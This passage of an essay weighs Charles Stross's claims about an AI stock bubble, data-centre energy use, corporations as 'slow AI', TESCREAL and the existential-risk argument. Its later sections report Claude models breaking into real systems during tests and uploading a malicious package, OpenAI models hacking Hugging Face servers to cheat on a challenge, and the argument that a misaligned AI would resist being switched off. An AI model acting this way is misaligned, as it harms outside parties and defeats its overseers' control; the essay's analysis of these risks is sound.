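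Some investors accept that generative AI is a bubble and don't mind. "I think it is a bubble, but bubbles are good for innovation," the venture capitalist Steve Jang told Fortune (2025). He argued that new industries need the excitement to attract talent and money, though he conceded that it is bad when bubbles pop. Jang has a financial interest in such excitement, but the dot-com boom did leave behind fibre-optic cables and a few very large companies.

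### The fall so far

Technology shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 5.5% and closed at 24,315, about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). On 4 December it stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026). The chip makers' index did worse, losing a quarter of its value over October and November.

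Stross expected this crash to dwarf earlier ones, which were much larger than the fall so far. The Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and the S&P 500 fell by 57% between October 2007 and March 2009. To match the first crash, the Nasdaq would have to drop from its October record to about 6,000. It closed at about 22,700 on the day Stross posted "The pivot" and was still above that level in December 2026, so investors who had ignored him and held on were ahead.

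This doesn't refute him, because the dot-com crash took two and a half years and its first weeks didn't show how deep it would go. But he wrote in October 2025 that "This can't go on", and it went on for another year. A bubble prediction without a date is hard to use, because someone who sells too early can miss gains as large as the losses they would have suffered in the crash.

### Coal, reactors and laptops

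Stross's argument about AI and energy is part of a larger argument that solar power is about to make oil and coal reserves worthless. "The pivot" traces the fall in solar module prices from $96 a watt in the mid-1970s to $0.62 in 2012, and notes that China installed 198 gigawatts in the first five months of 2025. Stross mistakenly writes that in 2024 China reached a net-zero goal it had set for 2030. The target China met six years early was for wind and solar capacity. It aims for its emissions to peak before 2030 and to reach net zero by 2060.

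His two remarks on data centres seem to conflict, but they differ mostly in timescale. In September 2025 he wrote that data centres are so inefficient that they keep old fossil fuel plants burning. In October he wrote that they won't keep the coal mines running or the nuclear reactors "building out". A power company can keep an old plant open for a few more years to meet new demand, and still close it when that demand disappears or solar power undercuts it. Also, many fossil fuel plants burn gas, so they can stay open while coal mines close.

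The September claim is true of some plants. In July 2025, regulators in Georgia let the state's main electricity company run coal units past their planned closing dates, after it had forecast a surge in demand from data centres. Nationally, the effect is smaller than Stross's wording suggests. Crooked Timber assumes that a quarter of OpenAI's $8 billion goes on electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, which comes to 20 terawatt-hours a year. That is the output of two large power stations, or about 0.5% of American demand. Doubling it to include the rest of the industry gives 1%. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed quarter and leaves out the electricity used to train models. But even if the total were a few times higher, it would explain only why particular plants stay open, not why the country still burns fossil fuels.

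The energy analyst Amory Lovins supports Stross's October claim. Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry expected information technology to need half the nation's electricity by 2020, and therefore wanted many more coal-fired power stations. People believed the forecast, which was wildly wrong. Lovins considers AI's future demand just as uncertain, partly because its technical efficiency quadruples roughly every year, and warns that companies could waste hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and power supplies. Those efficiency gains also weaken Stross's September complaint, although growing use can cancel them out.

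The evidence on nuclear power is mixed. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner would restart. The deal showed how much a technology company would pay for steady power, but reopening a reactor is much easier than building one. Stross expects small modular reactors, which would be built largely in factories, to "fizzle" because solar panels and batteries are so cheap. Google ordered power from a series of them in October 2024, with the first due by 2030. A year earlier, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities had cancelled the leading American project because of rising costs. The orders show that there are willing customers, but Stross's prediction would be disproved only if the reactors were finished.

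Cheap solar panels may not be enough to settle the choice. In a comment under a copy of *The pivot*, Philipp Leser, who had spent five years on a large European energy trading floor, agreed with most of the post but pointed out that nobody has a great way to store summer's electricity for winter. Data centres run all year, so their owners may pay extra for a source that supplies power year-round.

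If Stross is right that electricity will soon be almost too cheap to meter, AI companies will benefit. On Crooked Timber's assumption, free electricity would cut OpenAI's cost of answering queries by a quarter.

His last prediction is that, "to the limited extent that LLMs are useful", people will switch to local models. This is already practical for modest jobs like the manuscript index he would like for himself. Several developers publish their trained models for anyone to download, and at the end of 2026 the best of these were only months behind the leading commercial ones. But the largest need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, and the fastest-growing work, such as programming with agents, mostly runs in data centres. METR noted that by February 2026 Claude Code alone was writing about 4% of the changes submitted to GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

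A model running on a laptop still uses electricity, and a data centre that serves thousands of people at once can often answer each of them with less energy. A crash could even delay the shift that Stross expects. After 2000, buyers bought bankrupt companies' fibre-optic networks for a fraction of what they had cost, and internet traffic became cheaper. If AI companies fail in the same way, new owners will probably take over their data centres and be able to afford to charge less.

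## Hype and existential risk

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solnit (2026) quotes the message in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* and notes that some readers took it for a publicity stunt.

Stross thinks that harmful artificial agents have existed for centuries, in the form of corporations, and that the billionaires who talk about future ones took their ideas from bad science fiction.

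### Slow AI

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Germany in December 2017, Stross claimed that artificial intelligence arrived no later than 1844, when a British law allowed anyone to register a company for a fee. He calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. They are legal persons, they pursue goals, and they take over their rivals. They can replace any employee, including the chief executive, much as a body replaces its cells.

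His comparison relies on a thought experiment called the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can improve itself but can't change its goal, so it ends up turning all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, whatever that does to the people who built it. Elon Musk was afraid of such machines, and Stross replied that Musk already owned several. Tesla maximises batteries, he said, and SpaceX maximises cargo in orbit. Whatever its stated purpose, every company has the underlying goal of bringing in revenue, because one that doesn't will go bust or be bought.

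Stross's main example is the car. Carmakers lobbied for the roads, fuel and favourable laws they needed. They formed a system with the oil, road-building and insurance industries that killed about one and a quarter million people a year in accidents. These deaths were an unintended side effect of selling cars.

Governments restrain companies through regulators, who gave us seat belts and crumple zones. Stross described two ways this fails. Companies can capture a regulator, often because the people who understand an industry have worked in it. The law can also come too late. Uber, for example, was eight years old when European judges ruled that it was a taxi service.

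In *Dude you broke the future* (2018), a MetaFilter discussion of Stross's talk, one reader objected that companies respond to customers, competitors and society, whereas the paperclip maximiser ignores everything except its goal. Stross had partly conceded this by saying that real companies have several aims. But feedback restrains a company only if it affects the company's interests, and a stranger's death on the road costs a carmaker little unless the law makes it pay.

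The reader could have added that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or go home at the end of the day. Software lacks those limits and works much faster, so the analogy makes a powerful AI look more dangerous than a corporation. Stross accepted part of this in the talk, when he said that our existing checks are "even worse against true AIs", which would change too fast for the law.

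### The Torment Nexus and TESCREAL

In 2021 the game designer Alex Blechman joked on Twitter about a science fiction author who invents the Torment Nexus as a warning, and a technology company that proudly builds it. Stross borrowed the joke for "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus", a talk he gave in Stuttgart in November 2023. He also made the argument in an essay for Scientific American, *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*. His examples include Musk's plan to colonise Mars, Jeff Bezos's orbital habitats, and the $10 billion Mark Zuckerberg spent on a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*.

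He believes a creed lies behind these projects, and he uses the label TESCREAL for it. Timnit Gebru, who used to help lead Google's work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the word from the initials of seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism aims to improve human bodies and minds through technology.
- Extropianism adds the settlement of space and the creation of new kinds of mind.
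- Singularitarianism expects people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism, which began as a mystical Russian philosophy, also imagines humanity spreading through the universe.
- Rationalism is a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason.
- Effective altruism uses evidence to work out how to do the most good.
- Longtermism holds that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

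Stross considers TESCREAL a religion. Twenty years after *Accelerando*, he told AFP that it is what happens when bright, technically minded former Christians "reinvent religion". Mind uploading is its heaven. In 2017 he pointed to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it, as its hell. In one of his current projects, humanity's descendants fight holy wars over the rules of an uploaded heaven that nobody has built.

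Stross's most serious complaint is about longtermism. In a passage of the Stuttgart talk quoted in *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we're living*, he says it discounts harm to living people, such as from climate change, for the sake of trillions who may never exist.

Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* replies that most of Stross's examples aren't dystopias, because novelists usually treat Mars colonies, long lives and orbital habitats as good things. *Snow Crash* is a better example for Stross, because its virtual world offers an escape from a miserable America. The essay also points out that Stross makes two almost opposite accusations. He says the billionaires misread warnings as plans, which would mean they misunderstood the books, but he also says they absorbed the right-wing politics of editors such as John W. Campbell, which would mean they understood them very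 well. They may simply have liked books that matched their views.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label picks out some shared assumptions, such as the belief that AI will determine much of the future. But the label also covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky thinks AI built with present knowledge would wipe out humanity and wants to pause research indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the best invention in history and that delay will cause deaths. Other people worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

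Brennan's reply also weakens Stross's complaint about longtermism. People who fear AI generally expect the danger within decades. Someone who agrees with Coxon is worried about people already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on trillions of future people. Whether AI should worry us more than climate change then depends mostly on the factual question of how likely each is to kill us.

### The existential risk argument

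The basic argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will become very capable, eventually far more capable than people.
2. Their goals may not match ours, because nobody knows how to specify or instil goals reliably.
3. They will act in the world, through computers, money, machines and the people they persuade.
4. Humans may fail to stop them.

If all four are true, AI could kill everyone or take away humanity's control of its future. Some versions of the argument add that this would happen quickly. Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink*, which is hostile to the argument, summarises a version in which superintelligence arrives faster than people can keep up and kills them before they can defend themselves. This claim goes further than the four premises, and a person can doubt it while still thinking the risk is serious.

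Since 2022, Stross does not appear to have said directly whether AI could cause human extinction, or how likely that is. He came closest in the Torment Nexus talk, shortly after politicians and technology executives met at Bletchley Park for an AI safety summit. In the extract included in *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), he describes the summit's "whole panicky agenda" as a product of stories by entertainers like himself, and adds, "I think this is bullshit." He accuses very rich people of using "shadow puppets" to attract investment and inadvertently distorting policy on privacy, face recognition and language models.

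This is an attack on where the fear came from and who profits from it, and it doesn't show which premise is false. A danger that first appears in fiction can still be real. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, decades before they were built.

Stross comes closest to rejecting the first premise, that machines will become very capable. In 2017 he saw little evidence that "human-like, self-directed" AI was coming soon, and joked that a machine with a human mind would spend its day on the sofa watching the Super Bowl. He expected "self-optimizing tools that defy human comprehension" instead, which would resemble our intelligence no more than a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull. But the premise doesn't require machines to be human-like. A 737 carries more than a seagull and flies much faster, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 show that a system can surpass specialists at difficult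 work whether or not it thinks as they do.

He accepts the second premise about corporations, and partly about software. In the 2017 talk he explained that a program can pick up prejudices from its programmers or its training data without anyone intending it. Microsoft had to take its chatbot Tay offline within days because internet trolls had taught it racism and sexism, a modest example of a system behaving in ways its makers did not want.

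Stross readily accepts the third premise. He told the congress that he expected four kinds of AI application, beginning with political propaganda aimed at individual voters, to do more damage to society than corporations had. His remarks on regulators amount to a version of the fourth premise, and he admitted that he had no solution to the problem.

Stross hasn't addressed whether a machine would resist the people trying to stop it. Brennan points out that we can switch off an ordinary faulty program while we repair it, but an AI with the wrong goals "won't want us to turn it off". It wouldn't need to fear death to resist, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. Stross argued in his 2011 essay that customers wouldn't buy a machine with a will of its own, but a machine could avoid shutdown just to finish the job it was bought to do.

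### Dangerous without a mind

Stross says that LLMs give no sign of sentience, but he doesn't conclude, as sceptics sometimes do, that an AI with no mind can't be dangerous. His theory of corporations implies that a program, like a company, can do harm without a mind. In a December 2019 talk at the University of Edinburgh, which *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) excerpts, he considered how Boeing builds the 787, an aircraft with about six million parts that no single engineer could design. He didn't think Boeing had "a mind as such", yet it showed drives like those of a living thing.

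Events in 2026 were a harder test than Tay. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

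The novelist Cory Doctorow, who wrote *The Rapture of the Nerds* with Stross, objects to the way people describe such events. In *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, subtitled "No, it didn't 'go rogue,'" Doctorow (2026) discusses a similar case, in which OpenAI's models broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a hacking challenge. Doctorow explains that a simple program prompts the chatbot for a first step, runs the commands it suggests, adds the results to the next prompt and repeats the process. The chatbot was trained on years of records from hacking contests, so it suggests what human contestants did, including passing messages through insecure websites. It also reproduces their boasting, which is why its messages read like a film script.

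Most of this explanation is useful. Dramatic messages are poor evidence that a machine has become conscious, and a program that copies a trick may have no intention of rebelling. But understanding how the loop works doesn't make the break-in less serious. Doctorow himself calls this a "*very* reckless way" to run autonomous malicious software, and warns that it can go wrong in much worse ways than a chatbot getting stuck. His account gives the owners of such systems more reason to worry about what they connect to the internet.

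Five days later, Guadamuz (2026) wrote in *Some things I believe about AI, until further notice* that people don't have to believe agents are sentient to worry that one could break into a computer and erase its files. Guadamuz finds extinction scenarios speculative and unpersuasive, so a person can share this worry without being a "doomer".

The four Claude incidents support the second premise on a small scale, since the models pursued an assigned task in ways their makers didn't want, and they plainly support the third. They provide little evidence about whether AI will become unstoppable. A human mistake made the incidents possible, and anyone who shares Stross's view of corporations will want to know why a company was testing hacking software behind a faulty barrier.

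### Overpriced but not weak

Sellers' exaggerations and investors' overpayment also don't prove that AI is feeble. Stross believes that AI is overpriced and that LLMs are "not intelligent", but he bases the first claim on the companies' finances and the second on how the models produce text. He also credits LLMs with considerable skill at generating persuasive arguments, which his theory about chief executives depends on. That skill can do harm if it leads the head of a large company to make a bad purchase.

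Price is a bad guide to power in any case. British railway shares collapsed in the 1840s, and railways still transformed the country.

Doctorow comes closer to treating the hype as evidence of weakness. In *AI solipsists and AI cynics*, he writes that without the "stock-swindle" we would call AI's applications "plug-ins" (Doctorow, 2026). He puts the spending at more than $1.4 trillion and says AI can't do the jobs it is replacing. In September he added that everyone who repeats a story about AI's terrible powers helps the companies raise money.

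He may be right about some of the stories, since vague talk of godlike machines does make a product sound valuable. But a company that admits its model broke into strangers' computers invites lawsuits and regulation, and Coxon gave up a job to say what he did. Doctorow's better explanation is that AI insiders have frightened themselves and are unreliable witnesses. That would make them sincere but mistaken, and he would have to answer their argument to show that they are mistaken. In *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers*, Sumner (2026) accepts that AI leaders may be liars and still thinks their products could cause a worldwide disaster.

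### Which harms come first

The two camps often want the same things. Coxon says neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly, and Stross would probably agree. Both camps distrust the companies' promises and think it is dangerous to let them regulate themselves. Brennan notes that Torres, who helped coin TESCREAL as an accusation, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky, one of the people accused, wants an indefinite pause.

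Some critics see a chance to ally with people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, is sure that it will not, but thinks the fear may strengthen the movement against big technology companies.

Stross and people who believe the existential risk argument disagree about which problems to tackle first. In 2023 Stross's list of neglected problems included rotting public infrastructure, private equity firms looting national assets, and social networks that spread hatred to sell advertising. Believers in existential risk would put preventing an uncontrollable AI above all of these, because nobody could repair the damage afterwards. Their priorities make sense if they are right about the odds, even to someone who cares only about people now alive. But if the chance is negligible, they are drawing attention away from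 people whom companies are already harming.

The order affects which laws each side should support. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) worries most about cheap AI-powered hacking and about a few companies using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. Strict licensing could have that effect, since large companies can afford to comply and small ones often can't. Stross's preferred future of local models would spread control more widely and protect users' privacy. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so that future would alarm anyone who thinks a sufficiently capable model could be catastrophic.
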